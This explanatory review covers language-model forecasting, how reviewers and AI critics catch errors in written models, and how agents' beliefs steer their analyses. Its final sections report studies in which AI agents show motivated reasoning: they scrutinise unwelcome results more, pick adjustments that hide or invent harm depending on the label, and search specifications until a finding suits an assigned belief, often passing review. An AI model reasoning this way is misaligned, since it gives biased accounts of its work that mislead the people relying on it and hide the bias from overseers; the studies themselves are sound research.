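new recoveries = γ × I

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day. If 4,500 of 5,000 people are susceptible, 300 are infectious and β is 0.3, there are 81 new infections that day. Updating the groups and repeating the step gives the forecast.

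Only 7 of the 24 models did better than this formula, and most of those seven were among the most capable. The formula used only numbers from the report the models had read, so the other 17 could have made better forecasts from the same information. But the researchers chose the formula, so the comparison does not show how well a language model would choose and run one itself. The formula also suits a simulated epidemic particularly well. The comparison covers just eight questions about four epidemics, and most of the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

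Where no standard equation existed, simple formulas had mixed results. In *FreeCiv*, a strategy game about rival civilizations, Lee and colleagues predicted each quantity by adding the changes seen in other games to its current value. The formula's error score was 0.070, against 0.402 for the best language model, but it used data from other games that was not given to the models. In a city simulator, 11 of the 24 models beat the same kind of formula.

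The direct answers in *FreeCiv* also underestimated high outcomes. At the longest horizon, results exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time, rather than the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts. For historical measles outbreaks in the United States, results exceeded them 82% of the time at 20 weeks. Game economies and epidemics can both grow quickly, so writing out a growth formula might correct some of this error. Lee and colleagues did not have the models write one.

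### Asking for a method in the prompt

It takes less work to ask a language model to reason in steps like those of a written model. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes-or-no questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other prompts added an instruction or reworded the request. The models could not search or run code, so all their forecasts were direct answers.

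| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 13.4 |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from a base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Split the forecast by time period | −0.008 | 16.2 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Make a Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Update a prior in Bayesian steps | +0.030 | 19.9 |

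Of these changes, only the harm from Bayesian steps was statistically significant. In a simpler analysis that did not account for differences between questions and models, both base-rate prompts helped significantly, by 0.016 and 0.019, though these gains are modest for models that scored about 0.21 on average. The 95% interval for the Fermi prompt runs from about −0.002 to +0.018, so the prompt almost certainly did not help these models much.

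The spread of the forecasts helps explain why the Bayesian prompt did harm. For yes-or-no questions, one can rewrite the Brier score as

Brier = 0.25 + mean of (p − 0.5)² − 2 × mean of (p − 0.5)(y − 0.5)

The second term is the penalty for moving away from 50%, and the third is the reward for moving in the right direction. The means and standard deviations that Schoenegger and colleagues report imply that the Bayesian prompt raised the penalty by 0.027. In their simpler analysis, the Brier score rose by 0.025, so the reward hardly changed, and the forecasts became more extreme without becoming more informative. Starting from a base rate also made forecasts more extreme, raising the penalty by 0.012, but it increased the reward by more than twice as much.

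This is not evidence against computing with Bayes' rule, because the models made up their priors and updates in prose, and no program did the multiplication. LEAP, which improved forecasts when it had a good prior, used a fixed formula for that step.

In a second experiment with 18 longer prompts, the researchers added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No prompt significantly improved the forecasts, and one written by superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) made them worse by 0.023. Under that prompt, the model has to give the odds of the event, then two or three related statements and the odds of the event if each were true, and finally an overall judgment. The prompt has no step for estimating how likely the statements are, so the model can't calculate the overall odds from the conditional ones and has to guess.

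### Squiggle AI

Squiggle AI produces a complete written model for the user to keep and edit. QURI, a nonprofit that develops estimation tools, built it to write programs in Squiggle, its own language for calculating with ranges. A user might ask whether restoring Notre-Dame or donating to a malaria charity is more cost-effective, and usually gets back 100 to 200 lines of code. At its release, the tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four steps:

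1. Generate a first version of the program, including some tests.
2. Fix errors until the program runs.
3. Check the results, and change the program if a test fails or an output looks suspicious.
4. Document the variables and assumptions.

Users choose how many times to repeat the last two steps. Most runs took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes and cost 10 to 35 cents.

The third step can catch a slip such as confusing thousands with millions. But a language model can only flag a result as suspicious by comparing it with what it expected. If it then changes the inputs, it may pull the result back towards the number it would have given directly. The tool logs each step, but the finished program does not show how much the estimates changed.

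The tool's main user, Ozzie Gooen of QURI, reported that building a model now took him 10 to 30 minutes, down from 2 to 3 hours. About 20 people attended workshops on Squiggle, and they strongly preferred the tool to writing code by hand. In the months before the announcement, 30 people outside the team ran the tool 168 times.

QURI had no quantitative measure of accuracy at release, partly because nobody knows the true answers to most cost-effectiveness questions. It warned users that the input ranges were often far too narrow and that the programs often left out important considerations. One program estimated that smoking gives a teenager social benefits worth $500 to $2,000 a year, an estimate QURI called clearly overconfident.

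Repeated runs could also give very different results, so QURI recommended making two to four models per question. Comparing them can reveal uncertainty that a single model's range misses, but it can't reveal a mistake that all of them share.

A later use of Squiggle AI shows how hard such results are to interpret. In early 2025, QURI announced a $300 prize for an interesting Fermi estimate. Researchers at ALLFED, a nonprofit that prepares for global catastrophes, responded with a comparison of two ways to protect essential workers in an extreme pandemic. They gave Squiggle AI no numbers, and it estimated that research and planning would be 34 times as cost-effective as stockpiling protective equipment, with a range of 8.5 to 140. When they told it to count only charitable spending, the estimate rose to 47 times, with a range of 23 to 100.

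The top of the range is about 16 times the bottom in the first result but only 4 times in the second. Leaving out government spending may remove some uncertainty, but the tool may also have used narrower inputs the second time. The researchers found the inputs reasonable. Their one example was an expert's figure of $20 billion for enough equipment, which fell within the tool's range of $4 billion to $20 billion. But that figure is at the very top of the range, so the range may well be too low.

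The contest did not measure accuracy either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the entries, with 40% of the score for surprising results and 20% each for relevance, robustness and model quality. Careful work would score well on robustness and model quality, but an entry could also gain points for a result that was surprising because of a mistake.

### Inputs for a health-economics model

Language models can also find inputs for a model that people have already built. Ganna, Wang and colleagues presented a small test of this, *Benchmarking Generative AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation*, at a conference in May 2026. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find five inputs in the published literature for an existing cost-effectiveness model of depression treatment. The inputs included probabilities, costs and utilities (numbers that express quality of life in a given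 state of health).

Two reviewers scored the results for accuracy, transparency, valid citations and other qualities. ChatGPT and Claude each received 10 out of 12 points, and Gemini received 9. The chatbots lost points mainly for incomplete information on uncertainty and for citations that were hard to trace, rather than for wrong values.

A Monte Carlo simulation's coverage depends on its input ranges, so incomplete uncertainty information is a serious gap. The three chatbots' inputs led to similar cost-effectiveness results, which is reassuring but could partly reflect reliance on the same publications. The test covered only five inputs, so it provides little evidence about how often such searches fail.

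All three chatbots finished within the researchers' ten-minute target. Ganna and colleagues consider this meaningfully faster than a manual search, but they do not report how long a person took to find the same inputs.

### Speed, editing and accuracy

Gooen's figures imply that Squiggle AI made modelling between 4 and 18 times as fast. This is useful even if the estimates are no better, since people can then model questions they would otherwise have judged intuitively. The added speed improves accuracy only if the program is better than the judgment it replaces, or if users spend the saved time checking inputs and adding missing factors. Researchers could measure the effect on accuracy by giving analysts a fixed amount of time, with or without the tool, to estimate quantities whose true values the researchers know.

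*Forecast-Dojo* measures its agents' accuracy, but a reader who disagrees with an assumption can't change it and recompute the forecast. Squiggle AI's users can change any line and see the new result at once, but QURI released the tool without evidence that its unedited results were accurate. Editing a program improves its answer only when someone notices which line is wrong, and reviewers often miss such errors.

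## How well reviewers find mistakes in an exposed model

Some faults in a written model are much easier to find than others. The table lists six kinds of fault, with an example of each from the coffee program and the checks that could reveal it.

| Fault | Example | Running the code | Automatic test | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that fails | A misspelled variable name | Reveals it | Reveals it | Often |
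| Wrong units | Cups per week entered as cups per day | No | If the result is absurd | If the units are labelled |
| Double counting | Adding office coffee to a share that already includes it | No | Rarely | If the definitions are written down |
| Badly chosen range | 1 to 3 cups per drinker when 5 is possible | No | Only impossible values | Only with outside data |
| Missing factor | Commuters and tourists | No | No | Only with outside knowledge |
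| Wrong question | Cups drunk instead of cups sold | No | No | If the reader has the original question |

Only the first fault stops the program. With the other five it still prints an answer. A unit error, for example, could come from a survey that reports coffee drinking by the week:

```python
cups = (1_000_000
        * draw(0.5, 0.7)    # share who drink coffee
        * draw(0.2, 0.5)    # share of cups bought outside the home
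        * draw(7, 21))      # cups per drinker, from a weekly survey

assert np.median(cups) < 1_000_000   # under one bought cup per resident
```

The median is now about 2.27 million cups a day, seven times too high. The last line is a test that stops the program if residents buy more than one cup each per day, so it catches this error. It would miss a smaller one. For example, if the source for the original range of 1 to 3 cups counts 150 ml cups but cafés sell 300 ml cups, the median should be 162,000. The program would still print 324,000, which passes the test, so someone would have to check how the source defines a cup to find the error.

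The missing commuters and tourists are harder to spot because every existing line is correct. The program needs an extra line for visitors, such as `* draw(1.2, 1.6)`. The only clue is that the program starts from the number of residents, while the question is about all the coffee sold in the city. A reader might notice this mismatch but would need outside data to know how much coffee visitors buy.

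Automatic tests can also be wrong. *Between the Commits* (2026) analyses a codebase written entirely by AI. Claude introduced errors in 15 of 105 coding steps and corrected them before saving the work. Eight of these errors were in the tests, three were failures to update the tests after a correct change, and only four were in the code being tested. The count excludes errors that nobody noticed, such as a test that shares the code's mistaken assumption.

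People seem to handle small bugs fairly well when they can run the code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked with AI-written code that contained natural or deliberately injected bugs, and 89.6% of 2,636 sessions succeeded. The injected bugs were mostly small, local changes. But unlike an estimate, a programming exercise has a known correct result to test against.

### A price formula that people could read

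Showing people a formula can make them worse at correcting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 3,800 people with a simple statistical model of apartment prices in New York. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and explained 82% of the variation in prices. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the formula. The formula used either two or eight features of each apartment.

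In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the model's predictions were much too high. The more extreme one had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

People who saw the two-feature formula were about 0.9 standard deviations better at guessing the model's predictions. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although simply following it would have improved their estimates. On the extreme apartment, people who saw either formula corrected the model less than people who saw only its output. The table shows this gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

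| Experiment | People | Set-up | How much less people corrected the model when they saw the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two extreme apartments, no guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 and 0.35 |
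| 4, with warning | 403 | The same, with a message about the unusual layout | 0.00 and 0.17 (not significant) |

A gap of 0.35 is modest, meaning that about 64% of people who saw only the output corrected the model more than the average person who saw the formula. For the less extreme apartment, which had two bathrooms, the gap in correction was not significant in the first two experiments. People who saw a formula still estimated that apartment's price less accurately than people who saw only the output, and people who had no model were the most accurate.

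Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula may also have guessed its inflated prediction and anchored on that guess. The fourth experiment removed the guess, and the gap remained. A message telling people to take the unusual layout into account largely closed the gap. This supports the overload explanation, because the message should have made little difference if people had simply trusted a readable formula more.

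The participants were members of the public estimating prices, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. But the researchers designed the extreme apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much extra bathrooms raised its estimates. A visible formula can therefore be very useful to someone looking for its weak points.

### Inspecting spreadsheets

Spreadsheets, like written models, compute an answer from visible inputs and formulas, and researchers have studied for decades how well people check them. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews this work. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people building spreadsheets alone made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. At that rate, a chain of 25 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in actual use found errors in 94%.

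Reviewers miss many of these errors. In nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 people in total, participants found 60% of the errors on average. Panko warns that omissions are especially hard to detect, particularly if the model's author has misunderstood the situation.

Seeing a model's formulas may help reviewers less than one would expect. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, asked 113 MBA students to find eight planted errors in a one-page spreadsheet. The students found about half, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the final numbers. Students found more errors on paper than on a screen but took longer. Printing each formula under its result did not help them find errors, but it seemed to reduce the number of correct items they marked as wrong.

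Planted errors may differ from those people make, so Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, used 97 errors that students had made while building spreadsheets. Other students found 56% of them. They caught 69% of execution errors, such as typing mistakes, but only 48% of planning errors, where the author had the wrong idea before typing anything. Planning errors made up 84% of the total. Missing factors and misread questions are planning errors, so the most serious faults in a written model are probably among the hardest to find.

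Two automatic checkers flagged almost none of these natural errors (0.5%). Checkers do better on faults they were designed to detect. Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2004 study by Anderson in which 65 people found 37% of planted errors on average and checking software found 27%. The software was much better than people at spotting a number stored as text (82% against 15%), but much worse at spotting a formula that covered the wrong range of cells (9% against 57%).

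According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), individual reviewers catch 50 to 60% of errors and teams catch up to 80%, and nearly all the gain is in the types of error that individuals find hardest to catch. If three reviewers each caught 55% and missed errors independently, together they would catch 91%. The teams' lower rate of up to 80% suggests that reviewers tend to miss the same errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) calls cell-by-cell group inspection the only method with demonstrated success.

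Inspecting code is also slow. *Thinking is Bad* recommends inspecting no more than about 200 lines in a session of about two hours, because people find fewer errors when they go faster. Squiggle AI's programs can be that long, so inspecting one properly could take far longer than generating it.

### Explanations and overreliance

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Many earlier experiments found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that the effect of explanations depends on how much effort checking takes. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, because checking the explanation then took much less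 effort than solving the maze, but not when it was easy. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to understand or a correct answer earned more money.

By this account, a written model should help reviewers find mistakes in its formula but not in its estimates. A reader can easily see whether the coffee program multiplies the right three numbers. But checking whether people buy 20 to 50% of their coffee outside the home takes about as much work as estimating that share from scratch, so a busy reader will probably accept the range.

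*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared people who saw only an AI's answer with people who also saw some form of reasoning. High-school graduates, randomly assigned to groups of 25, judged answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the language model's full reasoning accepted 75% of the correct answers and still 54% of the wrong ones. With an explanation that argued only for the answer, people accepted 74% of the correct answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against the answer, the figures were 68% and 47%.

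Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for the one-sided explanation, but the full reasoning increased acceptance only of correct answers. Showing reviewers arguments for and against an answer looks most promising for catching mistakes. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance.

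A larger experiment found a clear downside to AI explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles. Thirty percent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI's explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

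| Shown with the answer | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | About 40% | About 2% |

People who read explanations were fastest but missed most of the wrong answers. This was partly because the researchers had prompted the AI to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The explanations also led people to accept nearly all the correct answers, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups and would not have revealed the problem on its own.

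Seeing the AI's answer can also weaken a review. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped them when it was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answer did not show this pattern. An overseer could similarly estimate a written model's most important input before looking at the range the model uses. The third apartment experiment also supports this approach, since seeing the formula did no harm when people had already estimated the prices themselves.

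### Steps, plans and alternatives

People may prefer a format that makes errors harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct reasoning. With the most popular format, in which the reasoning began with a plan, they located only 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. When the reasoning split the problem into subproblems, they located 90.5% and raised false alarms on 20.8%.

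The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because, with 50 participants, each rests on only about 25 judgments: 7.7% and 20.8% match 2 of 26 and 5 of 24. The difference in locating errors between plain steps and plans is too large to dismiss because of the small sample. A plan may give readers a second account of the reasoning to follow without making any step easier to check. For a written model, this favors short code in the order of the calculation over a long introduction to the method.

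Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested a more realistic task. Marketing and sales professionals read plain-language descriptions of AI-written data analyses. The researchers told them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus for finding the most, but they still missed serious flaws. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the original description, and eight of nine noticed it in a version broken into clear steps.

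Adding two alternatives to each step reduced this to four of nine. On some other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives had little to do with those flaws. The groups are too small to show which format is better overall. People still missed omissions when the steps were clear. In the first survey, nobody identified the additional variables the AI should have included when predicting sales.

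### AI critics

An AI reviewer can read a long program in a few minutes and doesn't get tired. If it has the code, it can compare what an author says with what the program does. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a paper that reported testing its method on 1,000 random splits of the data. An AI reviewer read the code and found that the program used only 68 fixed splits. A reviewer who saw only the paper could not have discovered this.

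A single AI critic catches many errors but misses a substantial share. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 for about $0.30 per paper, and the worst found 30. Running the same model again did not reveal more errors, but all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions.

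Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were valid. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports both false alarms and missed mistakes for an AI checker of published AI papers. Researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged (83%), and it found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It was best at finding mistakes in formulas (67%) and worse at finding them in text (56%), which is mildly encouraging for written models.

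Language models quickly got better at finding errors in spreadsheets. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 now-outdated language models on a simple spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Each model found at least 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12. Several models missed formulas that left out a cost.

Finding most errors is of little use if the reviewer also rejects correct work. In *FinVerBench* (2026), language models checked financial statements for inconsistencies. With one checklist prompt, nine of fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 95 to 100% of the correct statements as inconsistent. A simple rule-based program raised no false alarms but found only 52% of the errors. Suppose 20 of 100 statements contain an error. The program would flag about 10, all of them faulty. A reviewer that found every error but had a 95% false-alarm rate would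 flag 96, so a person would still have to check almost everything. Claude Sonnet 4 found every error with no false alarms, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 was among the nine. At least with this prompt, the problem seems to be that models reject statements too readily, not that they are unable to find errors.

How much reasoning a critic sees can change how readily it rejects an answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. They kept the recommendation and the evidence the same but varied the account of how an AI had reached the recommendation, from none to a detailed description of its checks. The critics caught essentially every error, even when the description included a false claim that the AI had verified the requirement the restaurant failed. But longer accounts made some critics reject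 more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed.

The customer reviews did not always show which restaurant they described, and about 60% of the false alarms in that condition cited this problem. Labelling each review removed that complaint and sharply reduced false alarms, but did not eliminate them. A written model could similarly label each input with its unit, source and supporting passage. Chen, Zheng and colleagues always showed the critics the evidence that exposed the error, so their finding of near-perfect detection does not extend to missing factors.

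Some apparent false alarms are real findings. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its test penalised AI auditors for identifying a real second violation that the answer key had left out. Tests of reviewers should therefore include correct models as well as faulty ones, and people should examine unexpected findings before counting them as mistakes.

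People and AI critics can also catch mistakes that the other misses. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with several AI agents on three experiments. The agents often found problems through code and logs, and one noticed that a value the person had given was wrong by a factor of ten. The person checked whether the results made physical sense, but caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in the three experiments.

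## How prior beliefs steer an agent's choice of analysis

A written model can be free of errors and still be only one of many its author could have written. An agent checking whether a drug is safe has to decide which patients to include, which of their characteristics to adjust for and which formula to use. One complete set of such choices is a *specification*, and several defensible specifications can give different answers from the same data. If the agent's beliefs influence which specification it picks, a reader can see the whole calculation without seeing how those beliefs shaped the answer.

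In experiments published in 2026, most agents' beliefs influenced their conclusions even when they had to produce a quantitative analysis. The size of this influence varied greatly between agents, and newer ones seem better at resisting an assigned belief than a request for an impressive result.

### Identical data under different labels

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents data sets that were identical except for their labels. In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented patient records and had to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The exposure was labeled COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol use or "exposure X". In the election task, the agents judged whether fraud had shifted the margin by more than half a percentage point in the United States, Venezuela or "country X". In the military task, they judged whether an attacker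 would probably succeed in a conflict in 2028. The attacker was China against Taiwan, Turkey against Cyprus, or "State A" against "State B".

Yang first measured the agents' beliefs without any data, by having each agent compare pairs of claims 162 times per subject. All four rated alcohol as a more likely cause of throat cancer than vaccination, the Venezuelan election as more likely to be fraudulent than the American one, and Turkey as more likely to succeed than China. The agents then wrote and ran analyses of their own choosing, and reported an estimate and a yes-or-no conclusion. The experiment had 1,800 runs, with ten versions of each data set and five runs per label.

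The correct conclusion was yes in every task, but the data could also support other answers. In the medical task, the main measure was the odds ratio, the odds of cancer with the exposure divided by the odds without it. Adjusting for characteristics recorded before the exposure gave the correct ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. Adjusting also for later doctor visits and medication moved the ratio towards 1, which means no effect. This second adjustment is a mistake because the visits and medication may be consequences of the exposure, so adjusting for them can remove part of the harm from the estimate.

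In the medical task, three agents answered yes far more often when the label was alcohol than when it was vaccination. GLM-5.2, for example, answered yes in every alcohol run and in 12% of the vaccination runs. In the election and military tasks, yes was also most common for Venezuela and Turkey and least common for the United States and China, with the unnamed cases in between. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose conclusions depended on the label in the election task but hardly at all in the medical and military tasks.

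Yang also ran the medical task on data in which the exposure was harmless, so every "yes" answer was wrong. The table shows the gap between labels in the first version of the task and the rate of "yes" answers in the second.

| Agent | Harmful exposure: gap between alcohol and vaccination | Harmless exposure: yes for vaccination | Yes for exposure X | Yes for alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 points | 0% | 12% | 24% |
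| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 points | 2% | 26% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 points | 18% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 26% | 40% | 32% |

An agent can be consistent across labels and still be inaccurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers depended least on the label, but it wrongly said yes in about 33% of the runs where the exposure was harmless, compared with 12% for Claude Opus 4.8. When the harmless exposure was a vaccine, the three agents most affected by the label all made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol because their prior beliefs happened to favor the right answer.

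### Using a prior and protecting one

Different conclusions from the same data can both be reasonable. Suppose the records are ten times as likely if the exposure is harmful as if it isn't. Someone who already gives alcohol an 80% chance of causing throat cancer should raise that to 98%, while someone who gives a vaccine a 1% chance should raise it to only 9% and still answer no when asked whether the vaccine causes it.

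Yang therefore separates three descriptions of an agent's behaviour, each of which needs more evidence than the last. The first is a *framing effect*, which is any change in the conclusion when the description changes but the evidence doesn't, and which could be arbitrary. The second is a shift towards the agent's prior, which is consistent with Bayes' rule, as in the example. The third is *motivated reasoning*, in which the agent biases the analysis itself by selectively searching for, using or judging evidence to favour what it already believed. The second and third can lead to the same answer, so only the steps in between can distinguish them.

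Yang looked at what the agents did after they first fitted the correct specification. On the harmful data, Claude Opus 4.8 ran a further 4.5 commands on average when the label was vaccination and 1.1 when it was alcohol. GLM-5.2 ran 4.2 and 1.9, respectively. Checking a surprising result more carefully is good practice, but it biases the analysis if the agent stops as soon as a check gives the expected answer and leaves welcome results unchecked.

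The agents' choice of specification is better evidence. The table shows how often they reported an estimate that adjusted for the later visits or medication. This adjustment hid the harm in the first data set and falsely suggested harm in the second.

| Agent | Harmful: alcohol | Harmful: vaccination | Harmless: alcohol | Harmless: vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
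| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 used the faulty adjustment more often for vaccination when it hid harm, and more often for alcohol when it created harm. An agent that honestly believed doctor visits play a different causal role for vaccines than for alcohol should have used it more often for the same label in both data sets. Yang calls this reversal suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which seems right. But it rests on few runs (12% is six out of fifty), and the two data sets differ, so an agent could have learned something from them about how the later measurements behave. In the election and military tasks, the evidence from the agents' steps was weaker.

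The figures also imply that some of the bias entered after the agents had an estimate. On the harmful data, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered no in at least 70% of the vaccination runs but used the faulty adjustment in only 8%. So in most of the runs where it answered no, it must have reported an estimate without that adjustment and not drawn the conclusion the estimate supported. On the harmless data, Claude Opus 4.8 never reported the faulty adjustment and its average odds ratio was nearly the same for every label, yet it answered yes in 24% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs.

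This looks more like the legitimate use of a prior. A real analyst who found that vaccination nearly doubled the odds of throat cancer would be right to suspect a flaw in the records. But a reader who wants to know what the data show gets a mixture of the data and the agent's opinion, and may then count that opinion twice. In the example above, a reader who also gives the vaccine a 1% chance of causing harm should end at 9%. If the reader mistakes the agent's 9% for a neutral summary of the evidence and combines it with that 1%, the result is about 0.1%, although the evidence favoured harm. A reader can take the prior out of a formula that keeps it as a separate number, as Chen and colleagues' forecasting system does, but cannot do this when the prior acts through the choice of adjustments.

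Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between vaccination and alcohol but did not close it. Yang repeated the harmful version with GLM-5.2 and added a sentence saying that the target was the total causal effect. The share of yes answers for vaccination rose from 12% to 28%, and then to 46% when he also labelled the visits and medication as measurements taken after the exposure. The share for alcohol stayed at 100%, so the gap fell from 88 to 72 to 54 points. Over the same steps, the gap between the average odds ratios fell from about 0.41 to 0.33 to 0.15. Together, the two changes removed nearly two thirds of the gap in the estimates but less than two fifths of the gap in the conclusions. One would expect this if part of the prior affects how the agent interprets its estimate, which instructions about the specification can't change.

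### Opposing beliefs and ten rounds of search

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, assigned beliefs to their agents, whereas Yang studied beliefs the agents already had. Assigning them made it possible to compare agents that differed only in those beliefs. One of the paper's four questions was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and read a short description of itself as a scientist who wanted either much tougher or much looser immigration laws. Both versions ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither specified what result to find.

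Human researchers had already analysed the same survey data. Among 42 teams with a known position on immigration, those in favour of it tended to report that it raises support for welfare, and those against it tended to report the opposite. For each additional percentage point of immigrants, the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points of support. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points in the same direction, or 72% of the human gap. Agents with opposing beliefs also disagreed about the health effects of coffee, about social media and teenagers' mental health, and about gut bacteria and body weight.

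To find out how much of the gap depended on a real signal, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any true relationship. A gap of 0.8 points remained. Selecting results from noise can easily produce a gap like this. If someone runs ten independent analyses of pure noise, the highest result will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above zero and the lowest about 1.5 below. With a hundred analyses, the highest and lowest will on average be about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Analyses of the same data set are not independent, so the actual gap should be smaller, but two people who choose results from opposite ends of the range will still disagree when there is no true relationship.

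Each agent fitted a hundred specifications in ten rounds of ten, and saw all its earlier results before planning the next round. In the first round, the two groups' average results were almost the same on all four questions. The gap then widened steadily as the agents tried different specifications. At the end, each agent picked one of its hundred specifications as its finding, and on every question these choices fitted the assigned beliefs better than the average tenth-round results did. Both the search and the final selection contributed substantially to the gap between the groups' findings.

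The individual steps looked ordinary in the agents' notes. Two agents with opposing beliefs both found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent that opposed immigration recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The agent that favoured immigration wrote that the result "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to compare each country only with itself over time. That concern is sensible, and across all the logged analyses, comparing countries only with themselves made a positive result less likely. So the agent did not need to know which choice would help it, only to question the results it disliked and keep looking.

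Some choices did reliably favour one side. Analyses that measured immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the number arriving gave positive results more often. Agents in favour of immigration had about twice the odds of using arrivals. Both measures are defensible, so a reader who saw only one in the finished code would have no reason to object.

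### Review of the finished analysis

Reviewers accepted most of these analyses. After one AI had checked and repaired the statistical inference, a second AI from another company judged whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of 160, or 86%, and did not pass one side significantly more often than the other. The gaps described above are all between analyses that passed. Three experts with doctoral training in statistics or related fields also judged each of 40 analyses, without knowing that an AI had written them. At least two of the three experts passed 31 of the 40.

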